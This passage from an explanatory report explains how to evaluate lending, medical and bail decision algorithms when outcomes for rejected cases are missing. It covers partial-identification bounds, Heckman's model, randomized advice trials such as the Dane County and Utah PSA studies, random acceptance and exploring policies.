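For example, suppose card and loan outcomes agree for 90% of borrowers with irregular income, and 40% of rejected applicants with irregular income defaulted on a card. If the outcomes would also disagree for 10% of those rejected applicants, their loan default rate is between 30% and 50%, because the disagreements could all be people who would default only on the card or all be people who would default only on the loan. For steady income, suppose agreement is 95% and the card default rate among rejected applicants is 15%. Their loan default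 rate is then between 10% and 20%, and the overall default rate is between 18% and 24.6%.

The range depends heavily on the assumption about agreement. If the outcomes agree for only 80% of rejected applicants with irregular income, the range for that group widens to between 20% and 60%. The lender can't check the assumption, because it never sees both outcomes for the same rejected applicant. Agreement could well be lower among rejected applicants, for instance if being denied the loan pushed some of them into card debt.

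Medical researchers have used total medical spending as a proxy for how ill someone is. This proxy is risky if some groups have less access to care, because their low spending would look like good health. Comparisons between randomly assigned decision-makers also fit this framework, since they bound δ without a proxy.

### Heckman's selection model

James Heckman's model gets a single answer without MAR by assuming a particular mathematical form for the unrecorded facts. As Balachandar and colleagues present it, the model has one equation for the decision and one for the outcome:

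accept if a(X) + u > 0

outcome = b(X) + Z

Here a(X) and b(X) are weighted sums of the recorded facts, u stands for unrecorded influences on the decision, and Z for unrecorded influences on the outcome. The model assumes that u and Z together follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If they are correlated, the average of Z among accepted cases is c × λ, where c is the covariance of u and Z. λ depends only on the acceptance probability. It is 0.20 when the lender accepts 90% of applicants and 1.27 when it accepts 25%, and it approaches zero as the acceptance rate approaches 100%.

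The normal distribution suits outcomes measured on a scale, such as profit. Suppose the lender wants to know its average profit per loan if it accepted everyone with irregular income. Early in the month, its officers accept 40% of these applicants and earn an average of $147 per loan. Late in the month, when the budget is short, they accept 10% and earn an average of $226. The values of λ are 0.97 and 1.75, so c is about (226 − 147) / (1.75 − 0.97), or $100. At full acceptance, λ is zero, and the average profit is 147 − 0.97 × 100, or about $50 per loan.

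This answer depends on the bell shape. If u were spread evenly over a range instead, and the average of Z rose in a straight line with u, average profit would fall in a straight line as acceptance increased. The line through the same two points reaches −$11 at full acceptance. The lender's records would be identical in both cases, but it should lend to everyone only in the bell-shaped case.

The calculation also requires a variable like the monthly budget, which affects who gets a loan but not how profitable they would be. If people who apply late in the month are in more financial trouble, the estimate is wrong. Without such a variable, the lender would have two known numbers, the average profit on loans made to each income type, but three unknowns: the average profit across all applicants of each type, and c.

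When a recorded fact is measured on a scale, such as months of income, the model can produce an answer without a variable like the budget, because λ follows a curve while the fact's effect on profit is assumed to be a straight line. If the real relation between income and profit is curved, that curve could look like evidence of selection. Balachandar and colleagues describe the model without extra constraints as only weakly identified. They add that such models are even harder to fit when the outcome is yes or no, as default is, and may fail to recover the right values.

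### Known totals and expert judgment

Balachandar and colleagues propose two constraints that draw on knowledge from outside the records. The first, which they call a prevalence constraint, is the overall rate of the outcome. Suppose the lender knew, perhaps from a period when it accepted everyone, that 25% of its applicants would default. Since 84 borrowers defaulted, 166 of the 360 rejected applicants would have defaulted too. The rule's accuracy would still depend on how many of these 166 had steady income, but the range of possible values would shrink from 36 points to 12, running from 62.2% to 74.2%.

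Public health agencies often publish the prevalence of a disease, so this constraint suits medicine better than lending. The rate used must describe the same population and the same outcome as the records. If the lender's 25% came from before a recession, the range could exclude the true accuracy.

The second is an expertise constraint, which assumes that some recorded facts influence the decision only through risk. For example, a woman's height might affect whether doctors test her for cancer only through her risk of having it. Doctors' decisions are recorded for everyone, so the link between height and testing can be measured, and it then provides information about the link between height and cancer. The constraint fails if doctors misjudge a risk factor or if height affects testing for some other reason.

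The researchers prove that fixing one quantity in the model at its correct value does not, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise. In simulations, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and closer to the truth. The proof does not cover incorrect constraints, which can make a wrong estimate look precise.

They tested the approach on 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health study. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers used published statistics to set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among women without a mammogram. They did not apply the expertise constraint to race, deprivation, genetic risk or age, because these plausibly affect testing in other ways.

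Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical evidence. British screening starts at 50, so younger women who get a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk. With the constraint, estimated risk rose with age.

The researchers also checked the model against information it had not used. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk had cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. Women for whom the model estimated the most unrecorded risk were about twice as likely to have a family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the model. These checks suggest that the model ranks women sensibly, but they don't confirm that its estimate of the overall risk among untested women is right, because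 that estimate depends largely on the 2% figure and the women who returned may not be typical.

### Improvements that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

A lender choosing between algorithms may not need to know how accurate either one is. Liu and colleagues can sometimes construct a replacement algorithm that is better whatever the missing outcomes are. They connect this to US employment law, under which a selection procedure that harms one group more than another can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

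The method measures accuracy by the share of wrong predictions in each of two groups, and unfairness by the difference between the groups in how often the algorithm makes a given decision. Missing outcomes affect only accuracy, because the algorithm's decisions are known for everyone. The method fills in each missing outcome with the current algorithm's prediction. The current algorithm is therefore counted as right about every rejected case, and a challenger is counted as wrong about any rejected case where it disagrees. If the challenger is still more accurate for both groups, it would be more accurate whatever outcomes were filled in.

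For a single kind of applicant, changing the prediction is guaranteed to help only if the accepted applicants who proved the current prediction wrong make up more than half of all applicants of that kind, including the rejected ones. The earlier example of a lenient officer meets this condition, because 68% of all applicants with irregular income got a loan and repaid it. In the original files, the rule wrongly predicted default for 70 of the 100 accepted applicants with irregular income. But those 70 are only 17.5% of the 400 who applied, so the lender can't be sure that changing the prediction would help.

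When a guaranteed improvement exists, Liu and colleagues can construct the replacement that maximizes the smaller of the two groups' guaranteed gains. When none exists, the current algorithm would be impossible to improve on under some possible set of missing outcomes, but it may still be a poor one. They also derive the set of all trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that could be the best available. Different trade-offs in this set can require contradictory assumptions about the same rejected people, so a regulator can't assume that all of them are available to choose from.

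These results cover yes-or-no outcomes and one measure each of accuracy and fairness. They hold only if every kind of case includes some accepted people with good outcomes and some with bad ones. As of October 2026, the researchers had not applied the method to real data.

### Bounds on the largest errors

A model's average error can look acceptable even when the model is badly wrong about a few people. Mansouri therefore studies the average error among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Financial analysts call this measure conditional value at risk.

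Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for the lender's applicants with steady income and 30% for those with irregular income, and its error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A default produces an error of 0.81 for an applicant with steady income and 0.49 for one with irregular income. Under MAR, the average error is 0.14 over all applicants and 0.68 over the worst 100. With no assumption, the overall average is between 0.10 and 0.27, and the average over the worst 100 is between 0.60 and 0.81. Most of the uncertainty about the overall average comes from the 300 rejected applicants with irregular income. The 60 rejected applicants with steady income matter most for the worst 100, because their defaults would be the model's largest errors.

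Mansouri compared three models on 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of these, 53,367 had become loans with known outcomes. A model trained to give defaults extra weight had the lowest error on the worst 5% of accepted cases, at 0.661. After Mansouri adjusted this error to cover all applicants under MAR, that model had the highest error, at 0.813, and a gradient boosting model, which combines many decision trees, had the lowest, at 0.733. However, the adjusted figures depend on extrapolation as well as MAR, because 180,903 of the applicants had credit scores below LendingClub's minimum of 660 and none of them got a loan.

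A second experiment used only loans with known outcomes, so Mansouri could check the answers. In each of 20 trials, Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that changed the odds of default by up to a factor of three. An evaluator who assumed MAR would have ranked every pair of models and been wrong in 16 of 120 comparisons. When the limit on that factor was correctly set to three, the ranges for the worst 5% of errors were far enough apart to rank 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly. The other 23 pairs were left unranked.

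When Mansouri assumed a limit below two, none of the estimated ranges contained the true error. Even with the correct limit, the ranges contained it in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials. Widening them to allow for sampling error raised the count to 19 or 20. An evaluator would not know the correct limit for real rejected applicants.

A narrow range also doesn't show that a model is good. A forecast that gives everyone a 50% chance of default has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so missing outcomes create no uncertainty about its error. Its worst errors are much smaller than those of the models Mansouri trained, but its average error is almost twice as large, and it doesn't distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones.

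## Can two systems be compared when neither can be scored?

Suppose a lender wants to know whether its loan officers would make better decisions if they saw a computer's advice. If the officers act on unrecorded facts, the missing outcomes leave a wide range of possible error rates with the advice and another without it, and the two ranges will probably overlap. But if the lender randomly chooses which applications come with advice, it can estimate the difference between the two error rates without knowing either one. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and applied it to bail hearings.

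In their design, an officer decides every case, and chance determines whether the officer first sees an algorithm's recommendation. The design can be used even where the law requires a human to decide. Every case must have some chance of getting the recommendation and some chance of not getting it. The recommendation must affect the outcome only through the decision, and it must not affect decisions in other cases. The officers' decisions don't have to satisfy MAR or positivity, so officers can use whatever they notice at the interview.

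### Why the unknown part cancels

Call a case good if acceptance would turn out well (Y = 0) and bad if it would not (Y = 1). Suppose the lender divides 2,000 applicants at random into two equal groups, and its officers get advice for only one of them:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted, good | 600 | 590 |
| Accepted, bad | 150 | 140 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 250 | 270 |

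Officers can err by accepting a bad applicant or rejecting a good one. The lender can see that advice reduced bad acceptances by ten, but it can't count the wrongful rejections because it doesn't know how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

However, random assignment gives both groups the same number of good cases, G, apart from chance differences. Officers without advice accepted 600 of the good cases and so wrongly rejected G − 600. Officers with advice accepted 590 and so wrongly rejected G − 590. Advice therefore caused ten more wrongful rejections, whatever G is.

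The same argument works for shares of cases. In each group,

P(Y = 0) = P(Y = 0, R = 0) + P(Y = 0, R = 1).

The total share of good cases is the same with and without advice. If advice lowers the share of cases that are good and accepted, it must add the same amount to the share that are good and rejected.

The error rates remain unknown. G must be at least 600, because the officers without advice accepted that many good cases, and at most 850, because they also accepted 150 bad ones. Each group's error rate could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. But both groups made G − 450 errors in total, so their error rates are equal.

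In some comparisons, the unknown term doesn't cancel. For example, the lender can't tell which group's rejections were more often wrong. If G is 600, none of the rejections without advice were wrong, compared with 4% of those with advice. If G is 850, the order reverses, and the figures are 100% and 96%.

The calculation also fails if advice changes the outcomes directly. Suppose officers tell some borrowers that the computer flagged them, and 20 people who would have defaulted take more care and repay. The advised group then has 20 more good cases than the unadvised group, and the true increase in wrongful rejections is 30, while the calculation gives ten. Ben-Michael and colleagues rule this out by requiring a single-blinded trial, in which the people being judged don't know whether the decision-maker saw the advice.

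The comparison is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 cases per group, the standard error of the difference between the two error rates is about 3.3 percentage points, so this trial could easily fail to detect a real improvement of a few points. A doubly robust estimator can reduce the standard error by using recorded facts that predict decisions and outcomes. It also allows the method to be used when access to advice wasn't random but depended only on recorded facts.

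The same subtraction can compare two people. In the earlier example, two officers accepted 60% and 80% of randomly assigned applicants. Bad acceptances made up 15% of the strict officer's cases and 12% of the lenient officer's, so good acceptances made up 45% and 68%. The lenient officer therefore accepted fewer bad applicants and rejected fewer good ones, as a share of cases. We can tell this without knowing the overall default rate.

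### Which error costs more

Advice had mixed effects in the lender's trial, so whether it helped depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let ℓ be the cost of a wrongful rejection divided by the cost of a bad acceptance. The change in total cost per case, measured in bad acceptances, is

change in P(Y = 1, R = 0) − ℓ × change in P(Y = 0, R = 0).

For the lender, this comes to −10 + 10ℓ per 1,000 cases, so advice helps if a wrongful rejection costs less than a bad acceptance and does harm if it costs more.

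If a lender loses $5,000 on a default and earns $500 on a good loan, then ℓ is 0.1 and advice saves the lender $45,000 per 1,000 applicants. But D'Amour points out that defaults mainly hurt the lender, while wrongful rejections mainly hurt the applicants. A regulator who counted both harms might choose a much larger ℓ and reach the opposite conclusion.

D'Amour also relates the result to contraction, which compares failure rates at a fixed acceptance rate. Since good acceptances are all acceptances minus the bad ones, the change in cost can also be written as

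(1 + ℓ) × change in failure rate − ℓ × change in acceptance rate.

Advice lowered the failure rate (bad acceptances as a share of all cases) by one percentage point and the acceptance rate by two. Companies that track these two rates in randomized trials have the data they need to compare two systems, but they still have to choose ℓ. An evaluator who doesn't want to choose can report the values of ℓ for which the data favor each system.

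### An AI acting alone

The lender might also ask what would happen if the algorithm made the decisions. No group in the trial worked that way, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can only bound the answer. But they can run the algorithm on every past case and see where it would have disagreed with the officers.

Suppose the AI would accept 700 of the 1,000 applicants in each group. This is what the officers did with those 700:

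| Applicants the AI would accept | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by officers, good | 560 | 580 |
| Accepted by officers, bad | 100 | 90 |
| Rejected by officers | 40 | 30 |

The AI can be compared with the officers who got no advice. When both would reject an applicant, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference in their error counts. The officers accepted 90 people the AI would reject. Of these, 40 were good and 50 were bad, so the AI would make ten fewer errors on this group.

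That leaves the 40 applicants whom the AI would accept and the officers rejected. If all 40 are good, the AI avoids 40 wrongful rejections. If all are bad, it adds 40 bad acceptances. Overall, the AI could make anywhere from 50 fewer errors than the officers to 30 more.

Each of the 40 applicants can change the difference in cost by 1 + ℓ. With one group of human decisions for comparison, the width of the range is therefore

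(1 + ℓ) × the share of cases the AI would accept and the humans rejected.

If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the range is 2 × 4%, or 8 percentage points, wide. It is narrow when human decision-makers rarely reject anyone the AI would accept, even if they often accept people it would reject.

The advised group narrows the range. Its officers accepted 580 good applicants from the 700 the AI would accept. Because assignment was random, the other group's 700 must also include at least 580 good applicants. Its officers accepted only 560 of them, so at least 20 of the 40 uncertain applicants are good. The AI would make between 10 and 50 fewer errors than the officers without advice, so at equal costs the lender now knows the AI is better, apart from sampling error. If ℓ is above 1.5, the lender again can't tell which is better.

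In general, the evaluator looks only at cases the AI would accept and finds each group's share of good acceptances and share of bad acceptances. Subtracting the larger good share and the larger bad share from the share of all cases that the AI would accept leaves the unknown part, here 70% − 58% − 10% = 2%. D'Amour explains why the evaluator can't subtract more. The good applicants accepted with advice may be the same kinds of people as those accepted without it, so adding the two good shares could count them twice. Good and bad applicants can't overlap, so the evaluator can subtract both a good share and a bad share.

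Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that these bounds are as narrow as possible without further assumptions. Calculating them separately for each kind of case and averaging the results can narrow them further, because the more informative group may differ between kinds. But the evaluator has to estimate which group is more informative, and systematic mistakes in that estimate bias the bounds.

The AI can be any system able to produce a decision from the recorded facts, including one that gave no advice in the trial or didn't exist at the time.

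### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied both results to the Dane County experiment mentioned earlier, which randomly decided whether the judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). At an arrestee's first hearing, the judge either sets cash bail or allows release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In this report's terms, a signature bond is acceptance and cash bail is rejection. Besides the violence flag, the PSA gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime. A fixed formula turns the flag and both scores into a recommendation.

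The counts below come from the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and PSA both chose signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
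| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The advice had some influence, since agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The share of arrestees given cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it. The PSA seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many people got it.

It did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. With arrest for a new crime as the outcome, the researchers found no significant change in the overall error rate or in either kind of error. They also found none among men, women, white arrestees or nonwhite arrestees. The results were the same when the outcome was a missed court date or a new violent crime.

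The PSA acting alone would have been harsher than the judge, with significantly more unnecessary cash bail. The difference in releases followed by a new crime was generally not significant. The data favored the judge deciding without the PSA when ℓ, the weight on an unnecessary cash bail decision relative to a release followed by a new crime, was at least 1.78. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. The threshold for violent crimes is probably lower because only 5% of cases involved one, so most cash bail is unnecessary by that standard. The data did not favor the PSA at any value of ℓ between 0.01 and 100.

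The article concludes that the PSA's decisions are less accurate than human ones. Its evidence doesn't fully support this for new crimes, because the data don't show which decisions are more accurate when the two types of error are weighted equally. The results for white and female arrestees were also ambiguous.

The researchers then tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in April 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts the PSA uses and asked it to explain its decision. It too imposed much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, overall and in every subgroup, while the difference in bad releases was generally not significant. This result covers only one prompt and a model that is now old. The trial data are public, so anyone can test a newer model on the same cases, as long as its training data didn't include the outcomes.

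They also looked for cases where the judge should see the PSA's advice. The best simple rule they found showed the advice only for arrestees with fairly high risk scores and a violence flag, and lowered the estimated error rate by just one percentage point. All these results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

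### A second trial, in Utah

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyze a similar trial with 9,855 cases from four Utah counties. Here the judges were much harsher than the PSA. Their published figures imply the following shares of all cases:

| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Released, no new arrest within two years | 16.2% | 20.6% |
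| Released, new arrest within two years | 2.2% | 3.0% |

By the subtraction above, the PSA led to about 4.4 fewer unnecessary cash bail decisions and 0.8 more bad releases per 100 cases. If both errors count equally, the error rate falls by 3.6 percentage points. The advice helped unless a bad release counts more than about five times as much as an unnecessary cash bail decision.

But this doesn't show that the PSA helped judges tell risky defendants from safe ones. About 12% of the people they released without its advice were arrested again. With the advice, they released more people, and the additional rearrests amounted to about 16% of the additional releases. If releasing someone who is rearrested counts as much as detaining someone who wouldn't have been, extra releases lower the error rate as long as fewer than half of them end in a new arrest. Simply telling these judges to be more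 lenient might therefore have worked as well.

The Utah figures also show that the bounds on an AI acting alone become useless when judges often set cash bail in cases where the AI recommends release. Even with the PSA's advice, judges did this in 46% of all cases. If both kinds of error count equally, the range for the difference between the PSA and the judges would be about 92 percentage points wide, and data from the group without advice would not narrow it.

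Imai and colleagues instead assume MAR for the judges' decisions, which is more plausible in Utah than in most courts. Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same material, including the arresting officer's sworn statement. Single-blinding is also more plausible without a hearing, because defendants had little chance to learn whether the judge had seen the PSA.

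### What counts as a correct bail decision

Both trials evaluate what the judge ordered, which may differ from what happened to the defendant. Some arrestees pay cash bail and go home, while others get a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration authorities or another court want them held. Someone held this way may therefore count as a successful release.

The data also include outcomes for people given cash bail, because many of them get out. In Utah, when the judge chose cash bail and the PSA recommended it, about 23% of defendants were later arrested again. The missing outcome is how those people would have behaved if the judge had released them without cash bail.

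The error rates in Dane County depend only on that missing outcome, and Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Imai and colleagues show why it matters by dividing defendants into four types, according to whether they would be arrested again after each decision:

| | No new arrest after cash bail | New arrest after cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest after release** | Safe | Backlash |
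| **New arrest after release** | Preventable | Hopeless |

An evaluation based only on the outcome under release counts cash bail as correct for everyone in the bottom row. A judge who imposes it on ten "hopeless" defendants gets credit for ten correct decisions, though none of them prevents an arrest. The same evaluation treats the two types in the top row alike, even though cash bail leads to a new arrest for one of them. The problem is smaller in lending, because a loan the lender refuses can't default.

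Taking both outcomes into account requires stronger assumptions. Imai and colleagues have to assume MAR, and they can't let a decision's value depend on every combination of the two outcomes. But they show that when there are only two options, comparing judges with and without advice still doesn't require MAR, as long as the values attached to the two outcomes are added together.

### When advice changes later decisions

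The condition that advice in one case doesn't affect others may be the hardest to meet, because people learn. Suppose giving officers advice in every case would prevent 60 errors per 1,000 cases. If they learn from it and make 40 fewer errors per 1,000 in the cases without advice, the trial will show a benefit of only 20. If they instead come to depend on the advice and do worse without it, the trial will overstate the benefit.

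In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show that randomizing advice case by case gives biased estimates when people come to trust an algorithm too much, start ignoring its alerts or learn when to rely on it. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with changes in behavior over time.

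Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using only each person's first arrest in the study. This stops the judge from reusing what the PSA showed about the same person, but not from learning general lessons about risk. An earlier test on the Dane County data found no sign that advice affected later cases. According to Wang and Baiocchi, however, the researchers who ran the test acknowledged that it might have been too weak to detect an effect.

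Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing the decision-makers instead. Some would always get the tool's advice, some would never get it, and others would start or stop getting it at different times. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of adopting the tool everywhere. People who have just started show its immediate effect, and people who have just stopped show whether using it improved or weakened their own judgment. This design gives less precise estimates, and a court with only one or two judges has too few people to divide among the groups.

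## How can missing outcomes be collected, and what have they shown?

A lender that compares two randomly chosen groups doesn't need the missing outcomes. To observe those outcomes, it has to lend to some of the people its officers rejected. For example, the officers could decide as usual, and the lender could then give loans to a randomly chosen tenth of the people they turned down.

This restores positivity because every kind of applicant now has at least a 10% chance of a loan. It also restores MAR, as long as the lender adds the officers' original decision to X, because the draw does not depend on evasiveness or anything else the officers noticed.

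That last step is easy to miss. In the riskier of the two populations described earlier, half of the 300 rejected applicants with irregular income would default. If 30 of them get a loan by lot, about 15 default. Pooling these loans with the 100 ordinary ones, of which 30 default, gives a default rate of 45 out of 130, or 35%. Counting each loan made by lot ten times, because it stands for ten rejected applicants, gives 30 + 150 = 180 defaults among 400 applicants, which is the correct 45%.

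### How many rejected applicants to accept

In that population, 162 of the 360 rejected applicants would default. If a default costs the lender $5,000 and a good loan earns $500, each loan made by lot loses $1,975 on average. The table shows what different shares would cost and how precisely the lender could then estimate the default rate of all 1,000 applicants:

| Rejected applicants accepted by lot | 18 (5%) | 36 (10%) | 90 (25%) | 180 (50%) |
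|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected defaults | 8 | 16 | 41 | 81 |
| Expected loss | $36,000 | $71,000 | $178,000 | $356,000 |
| Standard error, percentage points | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The range for the default rate is 36 points wide with no extra loans, while a 95% interval is about 11 points wide with 36 extra loans. Further precision is expensive, since going from 90 extra loans to 180 costs another $178,000 and reduces the standard error by only 0.7 points. The standard errors for the rule's accuracy are the same in this example.

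Even the 36 loans would be a fair test of MAR. If rejected applicants defaulted at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same type of income, about 27% of them would default. The true rate is 45%, a little over two standard errors higher.

The lender could instead accept 100 of the 1,000 applicants at random before the officers see anyone. The officers would have rejected about 36 of them, so the cost is similar. But an estimate from those 100 loans alone has a standard error of 4.1 points, because it leaves out the outcomes of the lender's ordinary loans.

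The chance of selection can differ between applicants if the lender records it and weights each loan accordingly. For instance, a lender worried about its model's largest errors would sample more of the rejected applicants with steady income. Offering smaller loans would also save money, but it wouldn't show whether applicants would repay full-size loans, since people may repay a small loan and default on a large one.

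### Queues in which reviewers check only flagged cases

Insurers, tax authorities and content moderators often investigate only the cases that a model flags. Suppose an insurer's model flags 500 of 10,000 claims, and investigators find fraud in 300 of those 500. The model's precision is 60%, but its recall is unknown because nobody investigated the other 9,500 claims.

If the insurer also investigates a random 5% of those, or 475 claims, and finds five frauds, it can estimate that it missed about 100. Recall is then 300 out of 400, or 75%. Without weighting each of the five frauds by 20, recall would appear to be 300 out of 305, or 98%. The estimate is rough because it depends on only five cases, and a 95% interval for recall runs from about 56% to 90%. Investigating a larger share of the claims just below the model's cutoff would probably make the estimate more precise, since more of the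 missed frauds are likely to be there.

Diagnostic researchers can do the same by giving the definitive test to everyone with a positive result and to a random share of the rest. The thyroid study described earlier had no such random sample, so its correction is right only if surgeons did not pick out the more worrying lumps among those that tested negative. With random verification, the researchers would know the weights from the study design.

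### How many labels a comparison needs

*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) studies how many labels an evaluator must collect to choose between selective predictors, which answer their most confident cases first. The paper scores each model by the share of all cases it answers wrongly, averaged over all coverage levels from 0% to 100%. A confident error counts more because the model makes it even at low coverage.

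Suppose two models both predict repayment for the same two borrowers, but A is more confident about the first and B about the second. Their accuracy is equal whether or not the borrowers repay. If only the first borrower defaults, A's error as a selective predictor is 3/8 and B's is 1/8. If only the second defaults, these figures are reversed. In this example, an evaluator can compare the models' accuracy without labels but needs labels to rank them as selective predictors.

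Kuboyama's method checks after each new label whether the leading model would still win if all the unread labels were as unfavorable to it as possible. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labeling the cases on which the models disagreed, about 21% of the total, was always enough to identify the most accurate model but never the best selective predictor. Before collecting any labels, an evaluator could prove from the models' predictions and confidence rankings that labeling 20% of the cases would not identify the best selective predictor in 96 of the comparisons. Even an evaluator who knew in hindsight which labels to read would have needed 56% to 57% of them on average to identify it.

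In ten further tests, each with 10,000 images, Kuboyama compared three ways of measuring an image classifier's confidence. Finding the best one took 68% to 91% of the labels, while finding one within 0.0005 of the best took 50% to 67%.

These numbers are high because the method requires certainty about which model is better on a fixed set of cases. A random sample can show that one model is much better than another with far fewer labels, though with a small chance of error. But an evaluator who can collect only a fifth of the labels shouldn't expect to distinguish two models that differ only slightly.

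### Checking corrections against revealed outcomes

Evaluators can also use data from random acceptance to test the methods they use when they have no such data. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, note that most studies of reject inference have tested it on accepted applicants, which gives misleading results. They cite Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003) as an early exception. Banasik and colleagues had data from a lender that included outcomes for rejected applicants, and showed that accuracy on accepted applicants differed from accuracy on a representative sample.

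Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain. It had accepted 39,579 applicants in the usual way, rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the loans approved in the usual way, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

The researchers trained a model on ordinary loans, estimated its performance in several ways without using the random sample, and then compared each estimate with the model's actual performance on that sample. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of each method:

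| Method | AUC | Brier score | Bad-loan rate among the safest 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Weighting | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | not available | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Filling in outcomes from a score | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Weighting was no better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants, and the doubly robust estimator was worse. The researchers attribute these results to the difficulty of predicting errors from 2,409 recorded facts and to the changes they had to make to apply the doubly robust method to lending. Poor overlap may be another reason. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which makes MAR plausible but leaves little chance of acceptance for applicants who missed a cutoff.

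The method that worked best, which Kozodoi and colleagues call Bayesian evaluation, gives each rejected applicant a random outcome, using an earlier credit score to set the chance of a bad one. It then calculates the model's performance on all applicants, and averages the results over many repetitions with new random outcomes. This is a form of reject inference, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the score. In simulations where unrecorded facts influenced decisions, the method became less accurate but still beat the alternatives. Monedo could tell that the method worked on real applicants only because the lender had made the random loans.

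The random sample, with a bad rate of 66%, must also come from a different mix of applicants than the ordinary applications on file. Of those ordinary applications, 69% were accepted, and even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall bad rate would have been 58%. The paper gives Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%, so the files probably leave out many rejected applications.

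Corrections helped less with training. Only four of the nine methods the researchers tried ranked better overall than ignoring rejected applicants. The best one, their own, raised the AUC on the random sample from 0.798 to 0.817. Labeling every rejected applicant as bad lowered it to 0.668.

### Policies that keep exploring

A random sample goes out of date as applicants and the economy change, and a model that takes over the decisions can stop collecting the outcomes that would correct it. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, 2019) prove that a lender can get stuck this way if its initial cutoff is too strict and its learning algorithm changes the model only when the model makes a mistake on the data. If everyone the lender accepts repays as predicted, the algorithm has no mistakes to correct and never lowers the cutoff.

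They illustrate a similar problem with simulated applicants based on American credit scores, which run from 300 to 820 in their data. A bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid first lends to people above a cutoff score, trains a model on the results and then uses the model to decide who gets later loans. When the initial cutoff was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were almost useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

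Their remedy is an exploring policy, which ensures positivity by giving every applicant some chance of acceptance. One version accepts everyone predicted to be profitable and gives the others a chance that shrinks as their predicted results get worse. An applicant with a model score of −2 has a 12% chance, and one with −4 has a 1.8% chance. Decisions depend only on recorded data and a random draw, so MAR also holds. But each accepted applicant at −4 represents about 56 applicants, so estimates for this group are very imprecise.

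The researchers also simulated parole decisions using 2013–2014 records of offenders from Broward County, Florida. A fixed cutoff did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, they were ahead even counting the losses from their early experiments. Their release rates also differed less between white and nonwhite people. The simulation treated recorded rearrests as everyone's true outcomes, although some outcomes are probably missing from those records.

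How long it is worth exploring depends on how many future decisions the results can improve. Suppose a lender thinks a new group of applicants is equally likely to have a default rate of 10% or 40%. A good loan earns $500 and a default costs $2,000, so the lender expects to lose an average of $125 per loan. If it considers only the profit on the next loan, it will never lend to this group. Twenty trial loans would lose an expected $2,500, but if the lender then lends to the next 1,000 applicants in the group only when at most four of the 20 default, its expected profit from that later lending is about $107,000.

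In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) shows that when all applicants look alike, the best policy is to accept them as long as their estimated chance of repayment is above a threshold that rises as the lender collects more outcomes. Early on, a group that looks unprofitable is worth accepting because the lender still has much to learn. With several kinds of applicant, the lender can run a separate policy for each.

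Such a policy can permanently reject a good group. In the example, a group with a 10% default rate has about a 4% chance of producing five or more defaults in the trial, after which the lender would never learn of its mistake. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) shows that stopping for good can be optimal if the lender values present profit more than future profit. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, the best policies always keep some chance of acceptance.

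### When random acceptance is ethical

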